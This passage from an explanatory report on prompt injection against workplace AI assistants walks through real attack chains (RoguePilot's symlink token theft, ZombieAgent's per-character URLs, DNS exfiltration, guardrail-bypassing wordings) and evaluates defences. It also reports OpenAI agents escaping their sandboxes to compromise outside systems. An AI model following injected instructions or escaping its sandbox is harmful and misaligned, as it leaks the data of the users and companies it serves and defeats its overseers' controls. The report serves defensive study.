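| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | Clicks on the link | Image address, through Bing | 6.5 | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Uses Copilot normally | Image address, through Bing | Not public | 15 November 2026 |
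| ReLeak, files | Email | Uses Copilot normally | Link in a generated file, through background services | Not public | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Uses Copilot normally | Request from the code interpreter | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |

Nobody has reported a real theft by any of these routes. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and Cato knows of none affected by ReLeak. A lack of customer reports would be weak evidence that no theft occurred, since a victim sees little or nothing. Microsoft is better placed to know, because its own servers made the final request in most of these chains.

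The attacks differed most in how they got data out, and SearchLeak also differed in how its instructions reached the model. In every case the model followed an outsider's instructions while it had Dana's access to company data. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a means of exfiltration. Removing any one of them would stop the theft. A workplace assistant is of little use without private data, and a company can hardly stop receiving text from outsiders, so blocking exfiltration looks like the easiest fix.

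That repair has a poor record. Ravia had already listed Bing as a permitted image source in 2025. Varonis sent data through it in 2026, and Cato did so again in a chain that Microsoft patched five months after SearchLeak became public. Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security, as Aim did, but the patches confirm that the weaknesses were real.

### How well controls on the way out work

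Data reaches an outsider only when some machine sends a signal that the outsider can observe. Defenders can try to control that signal by removing URLs from the answer, restricting the domains that software may contact, inspecting outgoing requests for secrets, or cutting off network access altogether. Unlike warnings to the model, these controls work even when the injection has succeeded.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured the difference in a small laboratory system at eBay. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and had a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of a page, which the agent fetched automatically. The page's title, description, body or link text contained a hidden instruction to send a secret from the context to the attacker's server. The researchers combined these four hiding places with two ways of delivering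 the page and two ways of sending the secret, and ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

Data reached the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless. A safety check applied only to the answers would have missed nearly all of these attacks. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 control runs with benign pages.

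Half of the runs sent the secret in a single request, and the other half split it into four fragments. Splitting makes each request look less suspicious but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In total across configurations, the secret leaked in 238 of 240 single-request runs and 185 of 240 split runs. Sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of the single-request runs and 26.3% of the split ones. The reported rate for the first three requests of a split attack is only 15.8%. This can't be right under the paper's own definition, since any run that counts for the first request also counts for the first three, so the number of successful leaks is more trustworthy than these rates.

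Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the simplest attack, with 30 runs each. With no defence, every run leaked. A system prompt that told the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the leak rate to 66.7%. Tags around the page's text marking it as untrusted had no effect on their own, although Reddy and Gujral recommend them against EchoLeak. The system prompt and the tags together reduced the rate to 56.7%. A list of allowed domains stopped every leak, even though the model attempted one in every run. A check for suspicious addresses also stopped every leak.

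Two filters that looked for secrets in the requests had perfect results as well, but these are harder to interpret. One searched for words such as "password". The other blocked long parameters with high Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a string's characters are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the filter blocked values above 4.0 bits. The agent attempted a leak in only 23.3% of runs with the word filter and in none with the entropy filter. A filter that inspects finished requests should not change how often the model makes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids unpredictable strings when such monitoring is active, but it could do so only if it had information about the monitoring.

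The formula also misses short secrets, because a string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n. Nothing with 16 characters or fewer can exceed 4.0, so a salary, a login code or a four-character fragment of a key will always pass. Even the 20-character key in the paper's example of splitting has an entropy of only about 3.8.

The test favoured the attacker in some respects, since the secret was already in the context, the system prompt was minimal, and the model was weak by 2026 standards. Lan and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because their injected instructions were simple, and argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They tested no other model, so the 88% can't be assumed to hold for Copilot or any other commercial product. The contrast between the warning and the domain list is more likely to hold elsewhere, because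 the list does not depend on the model's behaviour.

#### Trusted services that fetch addresses

The domain list worked in the laboratory because the attacker's domain was not on it. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past a similar list in a real product because a browser's policy governs only the requests that the browser makes. When Dana's browser contacts Bing, the policy checks only that Bing is allowed. The address of Eve's server is inside that permitted request, but the browser treats it as text. Bing's machines then send the request to Eve's server, and the policy in Dana's browser does not apply to them.

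Web security specialists have long called this flaw server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a trusted server send a request of the outsider's choosing. Many useful features, such as link previews, reverse image search and embedded content, need a server to fetch an address that a user supplies. A large company's list of allowed domains can easily include several that offer such features. Taler advises defenders to treat any permitted domain that fetches addresses for users as a possible way out for data. Lan and colleagues also list permitted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere and legitimate domains that an attacker has taken over.

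A short list with no such services on it would be much stronger, but someone has to check every service behind every entry, and check again when a service gains a feature. Link removal requires similar care. The filter has to recognise every notation that the browser will turn into a request, which Microsoft's filter failed to do in EchoLeak. It also has to act before the browser displays anything, and in SearchLeak Microsoft's acted too late. Taler recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display.

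#### Blocked networks and prepared addresses

A system with "no network access" may still be able to send data out. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes this problem in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents. Its sandbox mode was supposed to isolate the code, but it still allowed lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. A lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner, so a program can send the owner data by putting it in the name, without loading a web page.

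The security company BeyondTrust used such lookups and their replies to run commands inside the sandbox and take data out. How much an attacker could reach depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. BeyondTrust reported the behaviour in September 2025, and it has a score of 7.5. Amazon decided that the behaviour was intended and advised customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode, which runs inside a private network, and to filter DNS traffic. *Silent Egress* tested only ordinary web requests, so its results do not cover this route.

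A stricter rule would let the model open only addresses that already exist in full. An attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, which The Hacker News describes in its report on Reprompt, gets around such a rule. The attacker supplies a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The model spells out the stolen text by opening the matching address for each character in turn, so a six-digit login code takes six requests. None of the addresses contains private data, but each choice among the 37 conveys log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits.

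Inspecting any one of those requests would reveal nothing, so a control has to check the sequence or what caused it. Lan and colleagues suggest comparing requests across a session and limiting their number. Limits slow the theft of a long document, but six requests are few enough to pass for normal browsing. Lan and colleagues reject asking the user to approve every request, because that would remove much of the benefit of automation and few users could tell whether a request described as "connectivity verification" is genuine.

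## Why models follow low-privilege text, and how far filters and training help

Blocking data from leaving is a late defence, because by then the model has already acted on an outsider's text. Developers also try to stop attacks earlier by screening text before the model reads it and by training the model to give less weight to text from outside. Both methods are meant to compensate for the model's lack of a reliable record of who wrote each passage.

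### How a model judges who is speaking

For a language model, the role tag that marks a passage as tool output is only a few more tokens beside the passage, whereas a program can look up a database row's owner and get the same answer whatever the row contains. Training teaches the model what the tags mean, but also how users, developers and documents tend to write, and Ye and colleagues found that style can override the tag. Using role probes, which measure how a model internally represents the speaker of a text, they found that injected text occupied the same part of that representation as the role it imitated. A command on a web page could take over an agent because it sounded like the user, even though its tag marked it as tool output.

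Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In their main demonstration, Ye and colleagues put fabricated reasoning into user prompts and tool outputs, and models treated it as their own. This attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with almost never in the baseline. The degree of confusion about the speaker also predicted whether an attack would work before the model had produced a single token. This supports the idea that the confusion is part of the cause.

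*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested whether system instructions outrank the user's messages in 363 models from OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then talked to the model as a user and tried to get the code. It succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. The study lists 50 of the others as pending and 17 as discarded, and does not claim that any model would resist further attacks.

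A model counted as broken after one successful attack, and the catalogue includes many cheap and niche models, such as those tuned for role-play. The attacker also typed its requests directly, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how often emails like Eve's succeed. The result still shows that a persistent attacker who changes tactics can get most of the models in the catalogue to violate the ranking at least once.

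### Requests that look like part of the task

Ranking instructions helps only when two of them conflict. An email that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the salary file openly conflicts with Dana's question about leave. But if the email instead says that the leave form requires the employee's current salary, the model can both answer Dana and supply the salary, which looks like doing the job properly. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance makes a similar point: the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible pretexts. Cato's researchers also found that Copilot ignored blunt commands but followed requests that looked legitimate.

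The product-offer experiment by Dong and colleagues tested this kind of pretext at six levels of pressure. The lowest level had only a form with empty fields for the customer's details. At the second, a memo asked for whatever age information was available, and at the third, it described all the fields as required for a review. The fourth memo warned that leaving fields out would block the product's launch, the fifth added the threat of an audit and rejection, and the sixth claimed that a compliance lead had overruled any instruction to omit them.

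The four privacy policies also grew stricter. The first gave the model no visible rule. The second was a general instruction to minimise data, and the third prohibited sending the four details unless their use was authorised. The fourth added that authorisation depended on the purpose and the recipient, and that the policy took precedence over memos and claims of authority. Each model received every combination of pressure and policy once, and the table shows in how many calls it copied at least one protected detail into its output.

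| Model | No rule (of 6) | Minimise data (of 6) | Details prohibited (of 6) | Strictest policy (of 6) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 (75.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 (20.8%) |
| All five | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 60 of 120 (50.0%) |

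The first column measures how readily the models fill in a form, since no visible rule marked the details as off limits. The other three columns, where the models had a rule, are more relevant to security. The models broke the rule in 40 of those 90 calls. Stating it more precisely greatly reduced disclosure by both DeepSeek models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed data as often under the strictest policy as under none.

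Haiku's low leak rate of 20.8% is partly an artefact of parsing failures. The researchers' software checked for leaks only in replies it could parse, and it could not parse 10 of Haiku's 24. Haiku leaked in 5 of the remaining 14, or 36%, which is still the lowest rate of the five models.

The models' visible explanations did not reliably indicate leaks. Dong and colleagues searched the replies for phrases in which a model mentioned the prohibition and then made an exception to it. Sonnet 4.6 used such phrases in 54.2% of its calls. The DeepSeek models never used them, although they leaked in 26 calls, so a monitor that looked for such phrases would have missed all 26.

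A model could also use a secret without copying it. To test for this, the researchers gave the two DeepSeek models customers with incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000, told them not to use income, and checked whether the product tier they offered changed. It stayed at "standard" in all 60 calls. In a control version that allowed income to determine the tier, both models chose the correct tier every time, so the test could have detected an effect. Under these conditions, the models copied forbidden data but showed no sign of using it covertly.

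The study is small, used synthetic profiles and executed none of the calls. It tested each combination of model, pressure and policy only once, so one different result would change a model's rate under one policy by 16.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the strictest policy runs from 14.2% to 44.4%. Dong and colleagues give no rates by pressure level, so readers cannot tell whether the threats worked better than the polite request. The study also did not include a blunt command for comparison. It put the task, the policy and the memo in one prompt with written labels. A product that delivered the memo as tool output might do better, because its model's training on roles would then apply. The Claude models were at least a generation old by late 2026.

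### Screening text before the model reads it

An injection classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and scores how likely it is to contain instructions meant for the assistant. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the text. A company can add a classifier to any assistant and update the classifier without retraining the main model.

Filtering is difficult because ordinary business mail is full of instructions. "Please send the signed contract by Friday" is an instruction from an outsider, and Dana may want her assistant to act on it. The classifier has to judge whether an instruction is improper, which depends on facts outside the email, such as what Dana has asked for and what the sender is allowed to read. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by addressing a human reader, and ReLeak got past it again more than a year later.

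Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless emails. Suppose a company receives 100,000 outside emails a day, ten of them hostile, and its classifier catches 99% of the hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it will flag about ten hostile emails and a thousand harmless ones. Only about one flagged email in a hundred is an attack, so the staff who review them will soon expect every alert to be false.

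Attackers can also adapt, using what they know or learn about a defence to change the attack until it gets through. Fixed test sets do not measure this, because their attacks stay the same whatever the defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the AI security firm Gray Swan and several American universities, states that detectors of embedded instructions have failed against adaptive attacks. Adding a second model to check the first does not necessarily fix this, because attackers can combine one text optimised against the checker with another optimised against the assistant, and the combination can get past both.

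Safeguards still make attacks less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the developer's published account of a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. The setting made a larger difference than the safeguards, because the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards.

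### Training models to rank instructions by source

The other defence is to train the model on examples of conflicting instructions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues trace the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. In a training example, the system prompt might tell the model to protect a code while a user asks it to repeat the code, and training favours the answer that follows the system prompt. This made models more robust, though they can still fail against attacks unlike those in the training examples.

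OpenAI now generates the attacks automatically with GPT-Red, an internal model it trains to find injections, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. It trains alongside a group of defender models and earns a reward whenever it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could score perfectly by ignoring all outside text, which would make it useless for answering a customer's email. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

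OpenAI tested the attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of an indirect-injection arena built by Dziemian's group. The group's public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) brought together Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios held back from the attacker's training. Human testers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. A defence tested only by humans would therefore have looked much safer than it was.

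OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. One attack it found early, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", appears to exploit the same weakness as the forged reasoning of Ye and colleagues. This attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, less than 10%. On the hardest benchmark for direct injection, Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. On several benchmarks for indirect injection, the kind that Eve would use, its accuracy exceeded 97%. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

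Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against GPT-Red. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of a "stronger" set of injections still succeed. In tests published by Anthropic, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded against Sol in 20.0% of cases. These figures do not contradict one another, because the tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts, but any one of them alone would be misleading.

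### Success rates and repeated attempts

The 20.0% comes from a benchmark run by Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's July system card. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts, and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, they succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases. Anthropic chose which results to publish and its own models came out ahead, although an outside firm designed the test.

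Later models have matched or improved on this level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

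According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. The tests used Anthropic's own software, which adds safeguards around the model, so the result measures filters and training together. The true rate of successful attacks could still be around 2%, because when no attack succeeds, the usual rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials.

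A low rate per attempt protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The next table compares this formula with published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for the oldest model, from November 2025. The tests differ, and only the two rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 show progress on the same benchmark.

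| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are always lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is largest for long series of attempts. One likely reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. In some, every attempt fails, while others are breached early and account for most of the successes. Repeated attempts on one well-protected target are therefore less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. An attacker who can choose among many targets will succeed more often by moving on to the weak ones.

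Email makes it easy to repeat an attack. If Eve writes to a thousand employees and each assistant retrieves her message once, a 0.2% success rate gives an average of two leaks. Each email can also give her more than one attempt, because it can enter the context again whenever someone asks a question that matches it.

Attackers can also make many of their attempts where the target company can't notice them. Anyone can buy access to a commercial assistant, test wordings on their own account, and send only the one that works. Cato's team did much of this work with AI agents. The success rate in a system card is an average over the attacks in the test, but an attacker who has tested wordings in advance will send one of the rare attacks that succeed.

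These rates also measure attacks in which the model does something the user did not want, usually something conspicuous like uploading credentials. A request for one unnecessary detail in an otherwise legitimate form is harder to score, because someone has to decide which details the task required. A model that scores very well on injection tests might still disclose too much in a test like Dong and colleagues', and nobody has published results from both kinds of test on the same current models.

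### Whether to rely on the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A reference monitor, which is software outside the model, would check each requested action against an explicit policy before carrying it out. The system must stay secure whatever the model outputs, so the argument applies even if the model is neither malicious nor weak. Blocking a request for the salary file counts as a success even if Eve has completely taken over the model.

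The paper gives two reasons for not letting the model decide. The meaning of an instruction in ordinary language depends on context, so a model can misjudge what the user authorised. Its behaviour can also vary from run to run, or change when an attacker alters the input slightly. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers robust, and attackers repeatedly evaded the defences. From this and similar results with language models, the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a model's learned separation of instructions from data.

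That is a conjecture, and one part of the case for it looks dated. The authors write that attackers have kept succeeding without a substantial increase in effort. But on the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 little more than a third as often as against its predecessor, so effort that used to be enough often no longer is. This does not refute the conjecture, which concerns attackers who keep trying after 15 attempts.

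Developers have made progress against prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this improvement more exciting than any of the model's other scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason OpenAI needed a stronger attacker. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red and use them to harden later models.

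Neither company claims that training is sufficient. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's March guidance, as Penligent summarises it, recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. The position paper gives similar advice. The researchers and developers also overlap in personnel, since Google develops models and Gray Swan runs the benchmark on which the developers compete.

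The position paper concedes that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks and the burden on other controls, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful. A monitor can enforce only the policy it has, and no one has a verified method for turning a request like Dana's into a precise policy. Agents also have to follow some instructions found in data, such as a service's documentation. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough, because a false fact in an email can lead the model to put the wrong value in a tool call.

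There is still dispute over whether a model can ever resist attacks well enough to be the only barrier. The published failure rates do not justify relying on the model alone to protect a salary file. A model with a 0.2% failure rate stops most attacks, but the company cannot tell which attempt will succeed, and a single success may expose everything in the context.

External controls can also fail, as they did in an incident at OpenAI. During internal tests with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got around the network restrictions of their sandboxes and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The sandboxes blocked direct connections but allowed access to a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Copilot's list of allowed domains had the same gap, because Teams and Bing forwarded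 requests to an attacker's server.

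## Where else it happens, with and without an attacker

In the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a stranger wrote the text and a company owned the data. But a scope violation depends only on whether the assistant can read data that the text's author can't, so the author needn't be a stranger and the data needn't belong to a company. A colleague is a low-privilege source relative to a private channel she hasn't joined, and so is a paying customer relative to other customers' records. Security researchers found all five of the weaknesses below.

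| Case | Who writes the text | What the author may read | What the assistant exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost (July 2026) | Anyone who can open a public issue | Public repositories | A file from a private repository |
| RoguePilot (February 2026) | Anyone who can open an issue | The issue and the code around it | A token that allows changes to the code |
| Slack AI (August 2024) | A member of the same workspace | Public channels | A key from a colleague's private channel |
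| ForcedLeak (September 2025) | Anyone who fills in a web form | The form | Sales leads and their email addresses |
| Supabase (mid-2025) | A customer who files a support ticket | The ticket | Access tokens from the company's database |

### From a public issue to private code

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Outsiders can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, let a team write standing instructions in plain language for an AI agent, which runs whenever a chosen event occurs. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the company Noma Security made such an agent act against its owner's interests in July 2026.

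Whenever somebody assigned an issue to a team member, the workflow's agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including the private ones. Noma opened an issue that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that one of the questions in it was about the contents of the README file in a private repository. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent fetched that file along with one from a public repository and posted both in a comment that anyone could read.

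GitHub had guardrails against this, and Noma tried several wordings before one got through. The one that worked added the word "Additionally", after which the model reworked its answer instead of refusing. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a reader who suggested that the word made the request look like a continuation of the current task. That would fit the finding that plausible requests work better than blunt commands, but nobody has tested this explanation here.

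According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, as it stood in September 2026, an agent's GitHub tools can by default reach the current repository and all public ones. A team has to supply an additional access token to let them read other private repositories. Levi therefore overstates the exposure when he writes that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository of an organisation that uses Agentic Workflows. But once a team supplies a token, the agent can by default read every repository the token opens, unless the team lists the ones it wants the agent to use. A team that adds a token so that its agent can consult one private library may expose many others.

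Noma proposed a note in GitHub's documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had not added the note and that the flaw had no fix in code. GitHub already offered a partial defence called integrity filtering, which hides content from the agent if its author is not trusted enough. At one setting, the agent receives only content that owners, members or collaborators have written or a maintainer has endorsed. That setting would have hidden Noma's issue, but an agent that responds to the public has to read their posts. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* also says the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The system tracked where private data went but did not yet block it.

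Two earlier attacks also used public text to reach private code. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked agents that used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes their malicious issue, which complained that the project's author was not widely recognised and, as a remedy, told the agent to read the README file of every repository the author had. Dataconomy (2025) describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that hid instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. When a developer asked about the pull request, Copilot used her permissions to search her private repositories, and the results leaked through GitHub's own image-forwarding service.

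In the Copilot Chat case, a developer asked the question and might have noticed a strange answer. In GitLost, an event triggered the workflow, so no user was there to notice. GitLost also needed no trick with images or links to get the data out, because the agent's job included posting public comments. A list of allowed domains would not have blocked the leak.

#### RoguePilot: a stranger's issue as the first prompt

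RoguePilot, a flaw that Orca Security discovered in GitHub Codespaces, exposed a credential instead of a document. Codespaces gives developers a ready-made programming environment in the cloud. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue she wanted to work on, the service immediately gave the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt. Orca first tested this with a request for a dark mode that ended with an order to talk like a pirate, and Copilot obeyed. GitHub also allows hidden comments in issues, so an attacker could hide instructions from the developer.

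The target was a token that Codespaces creates automatically, which usually allows both reading and writing in the repository. It sat in a file outside the developer's working folder, and a guardrail confined Copilot's file tools to that folder. The attack got around this in four steps:

1. The attacker prepares a pull request containing a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. This one points to the file that holds the token.
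2. The hidden instructions make Copilot load the pull request, which places the link inside the working folder.
3. Copilot reads the link and receives the token, because the guardrail does not check where links lead.
4. Copilot creates a data file that names a web address for its schema, a description of how such a file should be structured. The address contains the token, and the code editor requests it automatically.

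The attacker then reads the token in a server log and can take over the repository. The token is privileged data even if all the code is public, because permission to read a project does not include permission to change it. A scope violation can thus give the victim's own rights to the attacker, who no longer needs the assistant.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw. Orca advises vendors not to prompt agents automatically with text from issues, to restrict automatic schema downloads, never to follow links out of the working folder, and to issue tokens that have narrower permissions and expire sooner. The first recommendation matters most for the definition because, as in SearchLeak, the product itself put an outsider's words where the user's should go. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have followed them.

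### From one colleague to another

Aim Labs' definition covers only text from outside the organisation, so it would exclude a case from ten months before the term existed. In Slack, a workplace chat service, any member of a workspace can read public channels, but only members of a private channel can read that channel. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published in August 2024, shows how one member could obtain what another had written in private.

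The victim stores an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel where he is the only member. The attacker creates a public channel, also with just one member, and posts a message there about the same key. In it, he instructs the model to answer with an error notice and a link labelled "click here to reauthenticate", and to replace a dummy word in the link's address with the real key. When the victim later asks Slack AI for his key, the search retrieves both messages. He sees the error notice and clicks the link, which sends the key to the attacker's server.

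The user did not have to be in the attacker's channel, because Slack AI also searched public channels he had not joined. The answer cited only the user's own private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. PromptArmor also made Slack AI display a phishing link when someone asked for a summary of a manager's messages. That variant is prompt injection without a scope violation, because the answer did not give the attacker access to any new data.

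Slack first judged the evidence insufficient, replying that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels and that this was intended behaviour. This was true of the attacker's message, but the complaint was about the key, which was not public. The permissions on both messages worked as designed, and the leak occurred when the model combined the two. According to SC Media, Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published its findings.

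On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor first contacted Slack, Slack AI began to include uploaded files in its answers. An outsider could then have planted instructions in a workspace by hiding them in a PDF that an employee downloaded and uploaded to Slack without noticing them. PromptArmor considered this highly likely to work but had finished its tests before the change.

### From a customer to the company

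Businesses invite customers to write to them, and staff increasingly let an agent read what arrives. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, offers a web form that adds the details of potential customers, or leads, directly to a company's records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill it in. In the attack that Noma Security named ForcedLeak, an attacker uses the form to submit instructions along with contact details. The instructions have no effect until an employee asks Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to process the new leads. The agent then follows the instructions with access to the company's other records.

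Salesforce restricted the domains to which data could go, but its list still included an expired domain that anyone could buy. Dataconomy (2025) reports that in Noma's demonstration, the agent sent a list of leads and their email addresses there. Information Security Buzz adds that the data travelled in image requests, as it did in EchoLeak. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had patched it by 8 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce took back control of the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for everything its agents produce. Both measures restrict where data can go, but text from a form can still steer the agent towards records that the person who wrote the text isn't allowed to read.

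The Supabase case is simpler because the data leaves through the support ticket itself. Supabase provides databases for applications, and many of its customers protect them with row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user may see. Willison (2025) quotes the security company General Analysis, which describes a developer asking Cursor, an AI programming tool, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through an MCP server under a role called *service_role*, which bypasses all row-level rules. One ticket contains an instruction to read a table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Once Cursor has done this, the customer who filed the ticket can open it and read the tokens.

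Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, but conceded that the server can run at a higher privilege and did so in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database applied its rules correctly, and those rules exempt the role Cursor was using. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

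Supabase's engineers had already tried some of the defences from the previous section. They wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers. This reduced the risk but did not remove it, and Supabase's main advice became never to connect an agent to live customer data. It also offers a read-only mode, which would stop the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. Supabase still regards injection as the chief danger in that mode, because the agent can read the tokens and may have other tools that send them elsewhere.

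Supabase has since narrowed what an agent may do. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that since October Supabase's MCP server has checked the permissions of the token behind every call. For applications that offer their own MCP server, *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes a design in which every call runs with the rights of the signed-in user. If that user is the customer who wrote the ticket, the agent has only the customer's rights, so the attack exposes nothing the customer couldn't already read. If the user is a support worker who may read every customer's records, the design gives no protection against the attack, just as Dana had none against Eve.

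### When nobody attacks

An assistant can also give data to the wrong people without any hostile text. That is not a scope violation by the definition used here, because no low-privilege author influenced the output. The cause is related, though, since permission to read a document does little to establish where an answer based on it may go.

#### Answers in shared channels

Suppose Dana asks her question about leave in a group chat instead of a private window. The assistant searches with her rights and posts its answer for everyone in the chat. If the answer draws on documents d₁ to dₙ, and R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, then the members M of the chat should satisfy

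M ⊆ R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

Every member should have the right to read every document behind the answer. Only Dana may read all three texts that matched Dana's question, so an answer drawn from all of them could not go even to Hugo, who may read the salary file but never received Eve's email.

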